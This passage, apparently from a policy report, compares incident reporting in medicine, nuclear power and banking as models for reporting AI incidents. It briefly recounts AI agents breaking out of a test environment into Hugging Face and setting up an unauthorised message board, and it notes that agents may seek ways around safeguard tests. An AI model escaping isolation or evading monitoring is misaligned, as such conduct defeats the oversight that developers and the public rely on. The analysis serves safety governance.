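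Hospitals' internal reporting systems also miss a great deal. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), estimated that they captured 14% of the harm to patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Inspectors later found 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that hospitals answered questions about 266 of these events. They had failed to record 49% of them, and for another 16% the answer was unclear.

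The figures behind this apparent progress since 2012 are not directly comparable, because the later study also counted surveillance systems other than incident reports. Hospitals did worse at reporting events externally than at recording them. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that 15 of 94 recorded events met a federal or state reporting requirement, and that hospitals had reported five of those 15, though this is a small number of cases.

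Fear of punishment only partly explains under-reporting. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that in many of the unrecorded cases, staff did not consider the event harm or said it was not standard practice to record it. In a Finnish survey, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 43 of the 55 health professionals who had never filed a report said they would have done so if they had noticed a suspected reaction. No-blame rules cannot increase reporting of events that staff do not notice. The inspector general recommended that agencies agree on a common set of harm definitions.

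AI users are likely to be worse than nurses at noticing harm. A person who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot may never learn that it was bad. Collecting reports from several groups helps a little. In an emergency room study that Wei and Heim cite, staff identified the most new incidents, but patients and families found some too. A better remedy is to copy the inspectors, who looked for harm in a sample of patients rather than waiting for reports. An AI developer could have reviewers check a random sample of conversations to estimate how much harm its reporting system misses.

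### Drugs have labels

The main objection to borrowing from medicine is that regulators approve a drug for stated uses, whereas general-purpose AI has no list of approved uses. A drug's approval produces a label, which determines which adverse events count as "unexpected". Prescriptions give at least a rough count of how many people took the drug, and each report to the FDA has fields for the dose, the dates and the condition the drug was meant to treat.

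Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* supports part of this objection. The company consulted experts from eight fields, including pharmaceuticals and medical devices. The experts on genome editing and nanoscience, which also have many uses, said it was hard to set risk thresholds before anyone had chosen an application. This difficulty is real, although Microsoft sells AI models and has an interest in rules that concentrate on how customers use them.

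Not knowing how many people use a system is a bigger problem. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that without data on exposure, nobody can distinguish a more harmful AI system from a more widely used one. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tracks types of AI harm through phases, as epidemiologists track a disease, and this approach also needs better exposure data to reach its potential. Developers have much of this data in their logs. They could publish how many medical conversations a model had in a month without revealing what anyone said, although sorting conversations by use would introduce errors.

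A defender of the analogy can reply that medicine built its monitoring to catch effects that testing before approval had missed. The World Health Organization started its international monitoring programme after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) reviewed 462 medicines withdrawn from the market because of adverse reactions discovered after they went on sale. The FDA's definition of an adverse event also covers patients whose doctors prescribed a drug for an unapproved use.

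This reply is convincing on collecting reports, because a register can accept an account of harm from any use, foreseen or not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) could therefore sensibly propose "adverse event reporting" for AI. The reply is less convincing on sorting the reports. Without a label listing the expected harms, every serious event counts as unexpected, so the regulator can no longer use that test to pick out the new cases and read them first.

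A developer's published list of a model's known failures could serve in place of a drug label, but the developer would have a reason to write "may produce inaccurate or harmful output" so that every failure counted as expected. The FDA's requirement that an expected event match the label in severity and detail would help. If the list mentioned inaccurate medical answers, a tenfold overdose would still count as unexpected. Someone other than the developer would have to approve the wording, as the FDA does for drugs.

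AI failures are easier to investigate than drug reactions in one respect, because developers can repeat them safely. On the FDA's report form, reporters state whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and whether it came back when the patient started again. Doctors are reluctant to restart a drug to test this, since the reaction could harm the patient. An AI developer can repeat a failed request many times without hurting anyone, provided it has kept the conversation and the exact version of the model. Drug reports include a lot number so that investigators can trace a bad batch. Chatbot reports need a version number at least as much, because the developer can change the chatbot overnight.

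## Nuclear power: precursors, severity levels and accident probabilities

Drug regulators can learn from thousands of reports of harm, but severe reactor accidents are too rare to count usefully and too damaging to learn from one at a time. Nuclear regulators therefore collect reports of weakened safeguards and use them to estimate how close a plant came to an accident.

A series of barriers keeps a reactor's radioactive material away from people. Metal cladding surrounds the fuel, a steel vessel and pipes hold the cooling water, and a containment building encloses them all. Safety systems protect these barriers, mainly by stopping the nuclear reaction and cooling the fuel. Cooling must continue after shutdown because radioactive decay still produces heat, at first about 6% of the reactor's full power. Without cooling, the fuel can melt within hours.

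### Reporting a lost barrier

In the United States, a plant's operator must telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) when certain events occur. Section 50.72 of the federal nuclear rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, sets three main deadlines:

- one hour for a declared emergency, or for a deliberate departure from the plant's technical specifications (the part of its licence that lists operating limits and the equipment that must work)
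- four hours for events such as a shutdown that the technical specifications require, or an unplanned emergency shutdown of a running reactor
- eight hours for a seriously degraded barrier, or for any condition that could have prevented a system from shutting down the reactor, removing heat, containing radioactive material or limiting an accident.

None of these triggers requires an injury or a release of radiation. An emergency shutdown usually means that a safeguard worked, but it must still be reported because something made the safeguard necessary.

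At noon on 21 August 2024, staff at the Millstone plant in Connecticut discovered during maintenance that Unit 3's secondary containment boundary was out of service. The boundary is an outer enclosure that would limit the escape of radioactive material if the main containment leaked. The reactor was running at full power, and staff and the public were unaffected. The operator still notified the NRC at 7:30 that evening, half an hour before the deadline, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for August 21, 2024* (2024).

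A broken hatch latch put the same boundary out of service for about three hours that October. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for October 10, 2024* (2024) explains that staff first decided they did not need to report it immediately, but later realised they did because the boundary has no backup. This trigger exempts the failure of one component if other equipment in the same system could have done its job. Operators can also withdraw a report if the event turns out to be harmless. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 09, 2025* (2025) describes an operator that did so after a review of a hatch's design showed that the barrier had held.

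A second rule, section 50.73 in the Code of Federal Regulations (*Licensee event report system*), requires a written report within 60 days of certain events. These include events in which a single cause disables equipment in several safety systems, or two independent parts of one system. The report must explain what failed and why, how staff discovered it, which backups were available and how the operator will prevent a recurrence. It must also give the manufacturer and model number of each failed component, so an analyst can look for the same part at other plants.

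Nuclear operators also complain about paperwork. In 2000 the NRC stopped requiring some reports of little safety value, and in 2018 a petitioner asked it to abolish all immediate notifications of non-emergency events. NRC staff drafted a rule that would drop six requirements. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* estimated the net benefit at about $3.7 million in present value, a small sum for a national industry. The regulation in force in July 2026 still contained the full list of requirements.

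### The event scale and the 1986 convention

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale in 1990 to help officials explain events to the public. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below.

| Level | Official name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 |
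| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Vandellòs, Spain, 1989 |
| 2 | Incident | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 |
| 1 | Anomaly | Minor fault in a safety component, with ample protection left |
| 0 | Deviation | No safety significance |

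National officials rate an event on three criteria and use the highest rating: its effect on people and the environment, damage to radiological barriers inside the facility, and the loss of defence in depth, meaning the layers of protection that stop one failure from becoming an accident. An event that causes no release or damage can still reach level 3 if none of those layers remain. A "serious incident" on this scale can therefore be a near miss, as in aviation.

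At shut-down reactors and many other facilities, officials rate an event by counting the independent safety layers that remained. If the worst possible accident would be level 5 or above, three remaining layers give level 1, two give level 2, and one or none gives level 3. The same count gives a lower rating at a less dangerous facility. Officials can add a level if one fault disabled several safeguards, or if the event revealed bad procedures or a poor safety culture, but an event rated only on defence in depth never goes above level 3.

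At Forsmark, an electrical fault cut a reactor off from the grid and disabled two of its four backup power supplies. The other two worked and no radioactive material escaped, but Sweden rated the event at level 2 because the two failures had a common cause.

Early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident level 4, then level 5, and raised it to level 7 a month after the accident began. The scale is useful for comparing events afterwards, but emergency responders cannot wait for a final rating.

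Chernobyl led governments to agree on when to warn one another. The accident happened on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union announced it only on 28 April, after a Swedish plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a government to notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, if an accident has released or is likely to release radioactive material that could reach another country and matter for safety there. The convention does not restrict what states may build, unlike the arms control treaties that people also propose as models for AI. It requires notification at a much later stage than the American rules do, and the loss of Millstone's secondary containment would fall far short of its threshold.

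### Fault trees and event trees

Nuclear engineers estimate how likely an accident is using probabilistic risk assessment, their industry's name for probabilistic safety analysis. It combines fault trees with event trees. A fault tree, which aircraft designers also use, traces a failure back to its causes. An event tree starts from a disturbance and works forward through the safeguards, branching at each one according to whether it works or fails.

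In an invented example, a reactor loses power from the grid once every 20 years on average, a frequency of 0.05 a year. It then depends on two diesel generators, either of which can supply enough power. The fault tree for "no emergency power" has two branches:

- Both generators fail separately. Each fails to start 2% of the time, so the chance is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.
- A shared fault, such as contaminated fuel, stops both. Its chance is 0.0006.

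Either branch is enough to disable both generators, so the engineers add the two probabilities and get 0.001. They put this figure into the event tree. If both generators fail, a steam-driven pump may still cool the core until its control batteries run down, and engineers may restore grid power in time.

| Emergency power | Steam-driven pump | Grid power back in time? | Result | Frequency per million years |
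|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works (0.999) | Not needed | Not needed | Core safe | 49,950 |
| Fails (0.001) | Works (0.9) | Yes (0.9) | Core safe | 40.5 |
| Fails (0.001) | Works (0.9) | No (0.1) | Core damage | 4.5 |
| Fails (0.001) | Fails (0.1) | Yes (0.5) | Core safe | 2.5 |
| Fails (0.001) | Fails (0.1) | No (0.5) | Core damage | 2.5 |

The two sequences that damage the core add up to seven per million years, or one every 143,000 years. If the engineers had forgotten the shared fault, they would have calculated 2.8 per million years, too low by a factor of 2.5. A real assessment covers many more disturbances, including pipe breaks, fires and floods.

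An assessment can stop at any of three levels. Level 1 estimates how often the core suffers damage, as in the example. Level 2 estimates how often radioactive material then escapes the containment, and how much. If the invented plant's containment failed in one of every ten core-damage accidents, the plant would average 0.7 such releases per million years. Level 3 adds weather, population and evacuation to estimate deaths, illness and economic loss.

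The first assessment of this kind for commercial reactors was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which a team under Norman Rasmussen of MIT carried out for the US government. Its central estimate was one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. The world's reactors have run for a combined total of about 20,000 years, and five cores have melted or been destroyed in three accidents. The comparison is rough, because the study examined two American plants and Chernobyl had a very different design. Three of the five cores were at Fukushima, where a single tsunami knocked out the backup power of several reactors.

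A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the study used sound methods but greatly understated the uncertainty. The group also wanted the NRC to apply the same methods to real events as they occurred, according to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

### Design-basis accidents

Regulators had licensed the existing reactors using a deterministic test against a fixed list of "design-basis accidents". The best known begins with a break in the largest coolant pipe, and the designer must assume that grid power and part of the emergency cooling also fail. Under the traditional American limits, the fuel cladding must still stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), and no more than 17% of its thickness may oxidise.

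This test is useful when nobody has a reliable failure rate, but it covers only the accidents on the list. The Reactor Safety Study found that small leaks and ordinary disturbances, combined with further failures, contributed more to the risk than a large pipe break. The Three Mile Island accident was such a combination.

The NRC still uses both approaches. In July 2026 it proposed defining "design basis event" in its main reactor rules and letting operators use risk calculations to justify more plant changes without prior approval. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* quotes the agency as saying the calculations would not "replace or supplant the deterministic licensing basis".

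### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio lost its normal supply of water to the steam generators. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and stuck open, so cooling water escaped. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the system's pressure, and concluded that the reactor had too much water. They turned off the emergency cooling pumps. After about 20 minutes they realised the relief valve was open, and they stopped the leak by closing another valve. The reactor had been running at 9% of full power with new fuel, so it produced little decay heat, and the core was undamaged.

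Both the NRC and the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, looked into the event. In early 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at the manufacturer, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could have damaged the fuel. He wanted the company to tell operators at other plants not to turn off the pumps too soon. Another department questioned the advice, the discussion stalled, and the plants received no new instructions. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, also kept raising concerns about Davis-Besse, and finally met two of the agency's commissioners on 22 March 1979.

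Six days later, the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. The reactor was at 97% power. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it indicated only that the control system had signalled it to close. The operators saw the pressuriser filling and cut back the emergency cooling, as the Davis-Besse crew had. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The containment held most of the radioactive material.

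Before TWA 514 crashed, airlines had no channel for warning each other. In the nuclear case, the warning had reached people who could have passed it on, and an engineer had drafted the advice, but nobody had a duty to decide by a set date whether every similar plant should change its instructions. The current rule only partly fixes this. Operators must report listed events whatever the reactor's power level, so they cannot leave out an event like the one at Davis-Besse on the grounds that the reactor was nearly idle. But the written report only has to mention earlier events at the same plant, so somebody else has to connect events at different plants.

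### How close an event came to an accident

The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979 in response to the Lewis group's recommendations. A precursor is a real event that could have been the first part of an accident. Analysts enter it into the plant's risk model and calculate the chance that it would have led to core damage.

Analysts treat whatever failed as certain to fail. They give safeguards that worked, or that weren't needed, their usual probability of failure, because their success may have been luck. Suppose that the invented reactor loses grid power while one diesel generator is under repair. The plant loses emergency power if the other generator fails or the shared fault occurs, which has a probability of 0.02 + 0.0006 = 0.0206. In the event tree, 14% of cases without emergency power end in core damage, so the conditional probability of core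 damage is 0.0206 × 0.14, or about 1 in 350. With both generators available, it would have been about 1 in 7,100.

Analysts can also assess a fault that nothing exposed. If staff find that one generator would not have started at any time in the past 90 days, but the grid never failed, the analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage over that period. In the invented plant, the increase is about 34 in a million:

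(0.0206 − 0.001) × 0.14 × 0.05 × 90/365 ≈ 0.000034

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* classifies a fault as a precursor if it raises the probability of core damage by at least one in a million. A precursor is "important" if the increase is at least one in 10,000, and "significant" if it is at least one in 1,000. The NRC includes significant precursors in its reports to Congress.

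For events such as a loss of grid power, the minimum can be higher and varies by plant. In 2024 a loss of grid power at the South Texas plant counted as a precursor with a conditional probability of four in a million. A transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana did not count, despite its higher probability of six in a million, because Waterford's minimum was 18 in a million.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) shows that few event reports need detailed analysis. Operators filed 165 written reports that year. Analysts set aside 141 after a first screening, studied the other 24 and found nine precursors. A tenth involved a failed generator for which the operator had not filed an event report. Six of the ten concerned emergency diesel generators that had been unable to perform their function for 93 to 274 days. Plants test standby equipment regularly because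 it can be broken for months without anyone noticing.

The programme also shows why a simple count of incidents can mislead. Of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, two losses of grid power accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Analysts can instead estimate accident frequency by adding up the precursors' conditional probabilities and dividing by the years of reactor operation, which gives riskier events more weight.

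In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues used precursors to estimate the frequency of core damage, mainly for Western second-generation reactors. They found a large improvement since Three Mile Island, and a recent frequency close to the figures from plant risk models. This is encouraging, but their method borrows parts of those models, so the agreement is weaker evidence than an independent check would be.

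### INPO and WANO

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, after a presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards. They had a strong commercial reason to do so, because another accident at any plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them. INPO analyses events from across the industry and sends the lessons to every operator. It also sends teams, including staff from other companies, to inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The company's chief executive hears the grade in front of other chief executives, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

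After Chernobyl, operators from around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989 to run similar reviews and exchange reports. Neither body publishes its plant reviews, which encourages candour but prevents outsiders from judging whether the reviews are strict enough. INPO is backed by a regulator, the NRC, which can close a plant. After Three Mile Island, the NRC strengthened its oversight by stationing at least two inspectors at every plant, as Ortega notes.

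Davis-Besse came close to an accident again in 2002. Workers found that leaking boric acid had corroded a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the pressurised water. The NRC classed the plant's condition as a significant precursor. The system for sharing lessons was much better than in 1977, but the people who received them could still put off acting. Leaks of boric acid were a known problem, and the NRC had let the plant postpone an inspection by several weeks.

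### Which AI safeguards resemble barriers

Nuclear rules can require reports before harm occurs because engineers know what must keep working. They understand how a reactor produces heat, can calculate how long the fuel will last without cooling, and have failure rates from decades of experience with similar pumps and generators. The 95 operating US commercial reactors (Nuclear News, 2026) are at known sites, and the people at the controls hold individual NRC licences. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a model will behave, and a model may run in thousands of companies that no AI regulator licenses or inspects.

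Some AI safeguards do resemble barriers, because they are separate from the model and have a definite job.

| AI safeguard | What a failure would look like | Can someone observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of a test environment | An agent reaches a system outside the test | Yes, if a separate system records the traffic |
| Access controls on model weights | An unauthorised person copies the weights | Often, though a skilled thief may hide it |
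| Human approval of risky actions | An agent acts without approval | Yes, if the records are reliable |
| Monitoring of agents | Alerts or records stop | Yes, by staging a test event |
| Filters on harmful requests | More harmful requests get through than expected | Only as a rate, from repeated tests |
| A model's trained refusal to cause harm | The model behaves differently in a new situation | Not reliably before it happens |
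| Controls on a model anyone can download | A user removes them | Usually not by the developer |

The July break-in at Hugging Face involved the first kind of safeguard. A rule like section 50.72 would have required OpenAI to report the agents' unauthorised message board within hours of discovering it, even if no other company had been harmed. OpenAI says agents were already using such boards in May, but the rule would have led to a report then only if the company had known about them.

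OpenAI had also switched off its models' cyberattack filters for the July test. Nuclear operators take safeguards out of service too, but their technical specifications limit how long they may do so and require certain other equipment to work in the meantime. An AI developer could similarly allow a test without filters only after checking that the test environment is isolated.

The indicator light at Three Mile Island shows the risk of relying on a status display. An AI developer's dashboard may show that a filter is on even if the filter is letting everything through. Developers would need to test the safeguard itself, as nuclear staff do when they run a diesel generator for 24 hours. These tests are harder to trust when the safeguard has to contain an AI agent, because the agent may look for ways around the test.

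Deterministic tests are hardest to apply to a model's trained behaviour, which has no barrier that clearly holds or fails. A refusal that works in 10,000 test conversations may fail in an unfamiliar one. Touzet and colleagues argue that the opacity of AI models prevents developers from giving the strong deterministic guarantees that other industries provide, and they call for research into provably safe AI systems. Developers can still set deterministic tests for the safeguards around a model. For example, they could require that an agent's isolation hold even if the agent takes full control of the machine it runs on.

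The precursor programme's probability calculations are harder to apply to AI than its reporting rules. To calculate a conditional probability for the Hugging Face break-in, an analyst would need to know how likely the agents were to go on to do something worse, and no record of similar cases provides that probability. Fault trees could help organise the possible causes, but they would not provide it either. Counting the remaining safeguards, as the event scale does, needs less data. Investigators could establish which safeguards had failed and which were still working, although they might disagree about the worst accident those safeguards were meant to prevent.

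Nuclear incident reporting covers a small number of sites, so it is easier to adapt to the companies that train the most capable AI models than to those that use them. Only a handful of companies train such models, and a regulator could read their reports of failed isolation or stolen weights much as the NRC reads 165 reports a year, but it could not do this for every hospital or bank with a chatbot. These reports would also miss slow harms, such as a hiring model that disadvantages one group, because every safeguard may be working as intended.

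## Finance: loss events, numerical thresholds and impact tolerances

Banks have long dealt with the kind of continuing harm that nuclear-style reports would miss. They lose some money to fraud, typing errors and computer faults every week, and supervisors don't expect these losses to stop. Financial rules therefore mainly set how large a loss or disruption must be before a bank has to record it, report it or act on it.

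### Seven types of loss

The Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026) defines operational risk as the risk that a bank loses money because its processes, people or systems fail, or because of an outside event. The definition includes legal costs but excludes damage to the bank's reputation. The committee agrees common standards for bank supervisors around the world.

The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, which sets how much capital a bank must hold against these losses, sorts them into seven types. The AI cases in the table are invented.

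| Type of loss event | One of the committee's examples | An AI case that might belong there |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Embezzlement | A trader uses a chatbot to disguise unauthorised trades |
| External fraud | Hacking damage | A cloned voice persuades a clerk to pay a thief |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Discrimination | A model unlawfully favours one group of staff for promotion |
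| Clients, products and business practices | Model errors | A chatbot recommends an unsuitable investment |
| Damage to physical assets | Natural disasters | An agent running the cooling system lets a server room overheat |
| Business disruption and system failures | Software faults | The company that supplies a bank's AI model has an outage |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Data entry errors | A model misreads a decimal comma on an invoice |

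These categories describe what happened to the bank, whichever technology failed, so a single AI model could cause losses in several of them. The committee faced a similar problem with climate change, which can cause both storm damage and lawsuits. It suggested that banks flag climate-related losses in their records, and they could flag AI losses the same way without a new category. The European Banking Authority kept all seven types in its new classification and added 26 subcategories, according to ORX's *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy*.

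A loss enters the calculation only if it reaches €20,000 after the bank subtracts any money it recovered. Supervisors may raise this minimum to €100,000 for larger banks. The invented bank that overpaid an invoice because of a misread decimal comma would have no loss to count, since it recovered the money. Near misses therefore do not affect a bank's capital. Gomez and colleagues note that the Basel framework still treats them as useful for managing risk.

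Banks must group all losses with the same root cause into one event. If thieves steal customer data and use it to defraud hundreds of customers, the bank's refunds to those customers make up a single loss. Small amounts can also add up over time, so a loss of €16,000 in one year and €7,000 in the next counts because the total is €23,000.

However, this grouping applies only within each bank. If one faulty AI model costs 40 banks €15,000 each, the losses total €600,000, but none of the banks has to count its share. Money that a supplier pays to cover its own mistake is not a loss to the bank either, so an AI developer that compensated its customers promptly could keep many of its model's failures out of their loss data.

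### Why banks lost the right to use their own models

Large banks could once calculate their operational-risk capital with their own models, under a method called the advanced measurement approach. Each bank estimated the annual loss that it should exceed only once in 1,000 years. Few banks had much more than a decade of good data, so the estimates depended heavily on what they assumed about losses they had never seen. Banks with similar histories could reach very different figures, and a lower figure saved a bank money.

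In 2016 the Basel Committee concluded that the method was too complex, and that differences between banks' models had weakened confidence in reported capital. In December 2017 it published a new standard, which replaces the banks' own models and three simpler methods with one formula, according to BLSA's *Revised operational risk framework (Basel III)* (2025).

The formula starts with a measure of the bank's income and activity. The bank takes 12% of the first €1 billion of this measure, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of the rest. It then adjusts the result for its own losses:

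capital = business component × loss multiplier

loss multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (loss component ÷ business component)^0.8)

The loss component is 15 times the bank's average annual loss over ten years. Suppose a bank's activity measure is €2 billion, which gives a business component of €270 million. If it loses €18 million in an average year, its loss component is also €270 million. The multiplier is then 1, and the bank must hold €270 million. If it loses €36 million, the multiplier rises to 1.24 and the bank must hold about €335 million.

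Doubling the losses therefore raises the required capital by about a quarter. This gives banks a reason to prevent losses, but also to leave them out of their records. Supervisors may fix the multiplier at 1, as the EU and the UK have done, so that past losses don't affect the required capital. AI developers who calculate the probability of a catastrophe from their own models would have even less data than the banks had, and the same incentive to estimate a low number.

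### DORA's test for a major incident

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, covers technology failures at 20 types of financial firm. An incident under DORA is an unplanned event or series of linked events that compromises the security of a firm's network and information systems and harms its data or services. It does not have to cause a financial loss. Firms must report only major incidents, which they identify using the two-step test in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024).

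The firm first asks whether the incident affected a critical service. This includes any system that supports an important function, any service that needs a regulator's authorisation, and any successful malicious intrusion. If the answer is yes, the incident is major when either of two conditions holds. One is a malicious intrusion that may lead to a loss of data. The other is that the incident crosses at least two of these six thresholds:

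| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients, counterparts and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 clients; more than 30% of financial counterparts; more than 10% of normal daily transactions by number or value; or any client or counterpart of particular importance |
| Reputation | Press coverage, repeated complaints, a likely breach of regulatory requirements, or a likely loss of clients that would materially affect the business |
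| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime for a service that supports an important function |
| Geographical spread | An effect in at least two EU countries |
| Data | A loss or corruption of data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Cost | More than €100,000, before any recoveries |

An outage can exceed one client threshold without exceeding the other. In a bank with 20,000 clients, an outage that affects 2,500 of them exceeds the 10% threshold but not the absolute limit of 100,000. In a bank with five million clients, an outage that affects 400,000 exceeds the absolute limit but stays below 10%.

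A three-hour failure of an important service in two countries is a major incident even if it costs nothing and affects only 50 people. An incident that costs €5 million but crosses no other threshold is not major, although an incident that expensive would usually cross another.

The intrusion rule triggers reporting unconditionally. The Commission explains that a break-in may have serious consequences even if nobody knows them at first. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a bank in July 2026 instead of Hugging Face, the bank would probably have had to report it before finding out whether they had taken anything. It is unclear whether the break-in would have counted as "malicious", since no person had ordered it. DORA would not have required OpenAI to report anything.

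### Three outages that count as one

Recurring incidents count as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together pass the two-step test. Firms must check for such incidents every month, though the rule exempts the smallest firms.

In an invented example, a bank's payment app has 500,000 clients, all in one country. The same software fault stops the app three times. The outages delay few payments and attract no press coverage or repeated complaints.

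| Outage | Downtime | Clients affected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 50 minutes | 20,000 | €40,000 |
| 21 April | 50 minutes | 20,000 | €40,000 |
| 9 June | 50 minutes | 20,000 | €40,000 |
| Together | 150 minutes | 20,000 to 60,000 | €120,000 |
| Threshold | More than 120 minutes | More than 50,000 | More than €100,000 |

None of the three outages crosses a threshold on its own. The first two total only 100 minutes of downtime and €80,000 in costs. The third brings total downtime and cost above their thresholds, so the bank must report all three as one major incident. The number of clients is harder to determine, because the regulation does not specify whether a person affected by every outage counts once or three times, but the bank must report in either case.

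The same approach would help with the repeated small failures that AI laws mostly treat separately. But like the Basel rule on grouping, it only combines events within a single firm. If the fault hit 40 banks for 50 minutes each, no bank would have to report it.

### Reports in three stages

Once a firm has classified an incident as major, it reports in three stages, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets out:

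1. The initial notification is due within four hours of the classification, and no later than 24 hours after the firm became aware of the incident. It describes the incident, the criteria it met, the countries affected and how the firm discovered it.
2. The intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the initial notification, even if nothing has changed. It covers when the incident began, which systems it affected and what the firm has done to recover.
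3. The final report is due within a month of the latest intermediate report. It gives the root causes, the permanent fix, the costs and any related incidents.

The Commission kept the first notice short because the people writing it are also dealing with the incident. Banks get no extra time at weekends for the first two reports. Firms can later reclassify a major incident as not major, much as nuclear operators can retract a report.

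The 24-hour limit has a gap, because a firm that has not classified an incident as major within a day gets four hours from the time it does. This is sensible for recurring incidents, which may become major only at the monthly check, but it also means that a firm that is slow to decide can report late. California's 15-day deadline for AI developers has a similar weakness because it runs from "discovering" an incident.

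### DORA's first year

Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents for 2025, or 0.18 per firm, according to the *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) by the European Supervisory Authorities, the EU's three agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets. System failures featured in 51% of the incidents and cybersecurity in 10%. About a third affected more than one country.

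Almost 40% of the incident reports gave no cost, and another 10% gave less than €1,000. Some of these figures are probably wrong, because firms should have included the time their staff spent on the incident. Even so, a register based on cost alone would have missed many of the outages.

The count also includes multiple reports of the same failure. On 27 February 2025, a faulty storage component stopped the eurozone's main system for large payments for about ten hours. Every firm for which the outage was major had to report it, which helped produce a peak in that month's figures. Similarly, one failure at a company that serves many small banks can produce dozens of reports.

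Data quality was uneven. One firm applied the criteria differently for much of the year, which inflated its sector's total. Some firms entered dates where the form asked how much money they had recovered. Banks and payment companies had already been reporting major incidents under an earlier law since 2018. Most AI developers have no such practice, so AI developers would probably do worse in their first year.

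The low number of cybersecurity incidents may show that safeguards work, as the authorities suggest, but it could also mean that firms failed to notice intrusions.

The most useful finding for AI may be that 29% of major incidents began with a failure at another company. DORA requires firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, and the authorities plan to analyse it alongside the incident reports. A similar register of which companies depend on which AI models would let a regulator link a hospital's wrong doses and a bank's wrong payments to the same model.

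### Deciding in advance how much is too much

An impact tolerance is the most disruption a firm decides in advance that it can accept, whereas a reporting threshold applies after something has gone wrong. The Bank of England requires banks and insurers to identify their important services, such as payments, and set a tolerance for each, including a maximum length of disruption. A bank might decide that its customers can go without payments for eight hours. It must then test whether it could restore the service in that time after a severe but plausible failure, such as the loss of a data centre, and fix anything that would prevent this. Since March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances.

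The Basel Committee uses the similar term "tolerance for disruption" in its guidelines, and tells banks to assume that disruptions will happen. FSI's *Principles for Sound Management of Operational Risk (PSMOR)* (2023), a summary by an institute that trains financial supervisors, says that a bank's operational-risk reports to managers and directors should also include breaches of its limits. If the FAA had set a limit of this kind, it would have had to explain exceeding it when it let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying.

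Banks use a related method for fraud. Since some fraud happens every day, managers watch the rate of loss and escalate when it becomes abnormal. Suppose a bank normally loses €200,000 a week to card fraud and investigates any week above €290,000. A new scam that doubles the losses triggers an investigation at once. If losses grow by 2% a week, they do not cross the limit until week 19.

Whether the bank detects the slow increase depends on the baseline it uses. If it compared each week's losses with the average of the previous eight weeks, and investigated only when they were 45% higher, the increase would never trigger an investigation. The average would rise too, so each week's losses would be only about 9% above it.

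This method suits standing conditions because it does not need a single event or a starting date. Gomez and colleagues propose tolerances for continuing AI harms, and point out that banks could monitor losses this way only after agreeing on loss categories. A test for change also misses harm that was there from the start. If a hiring model has disadvantaged one group since its first day, the rate of harm never becomes abnormal. Regulators would also need an absolute limit, and somebody would have to decide how much discrimination or delusion to permit. A bank pays for much of the fraud it tolerates, but an AI developer would be setting limits on harm to other people.

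### Value at risk and the 2008 crisis

Banks have far more data on market prices than on operational failures, and their best-known risk model, value at risk, uses the price data. Value at risk is the loss a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example on one trading day in 100. In one common method, a bank takes the price changes of the past 500 days, applies each day's changes to what it owns now and ranks the results. The fifth-worst loss is roughly its one-in-100 value at risk. If that figure is $10 million, the bank should expect to lose more than that on two or three days a year.

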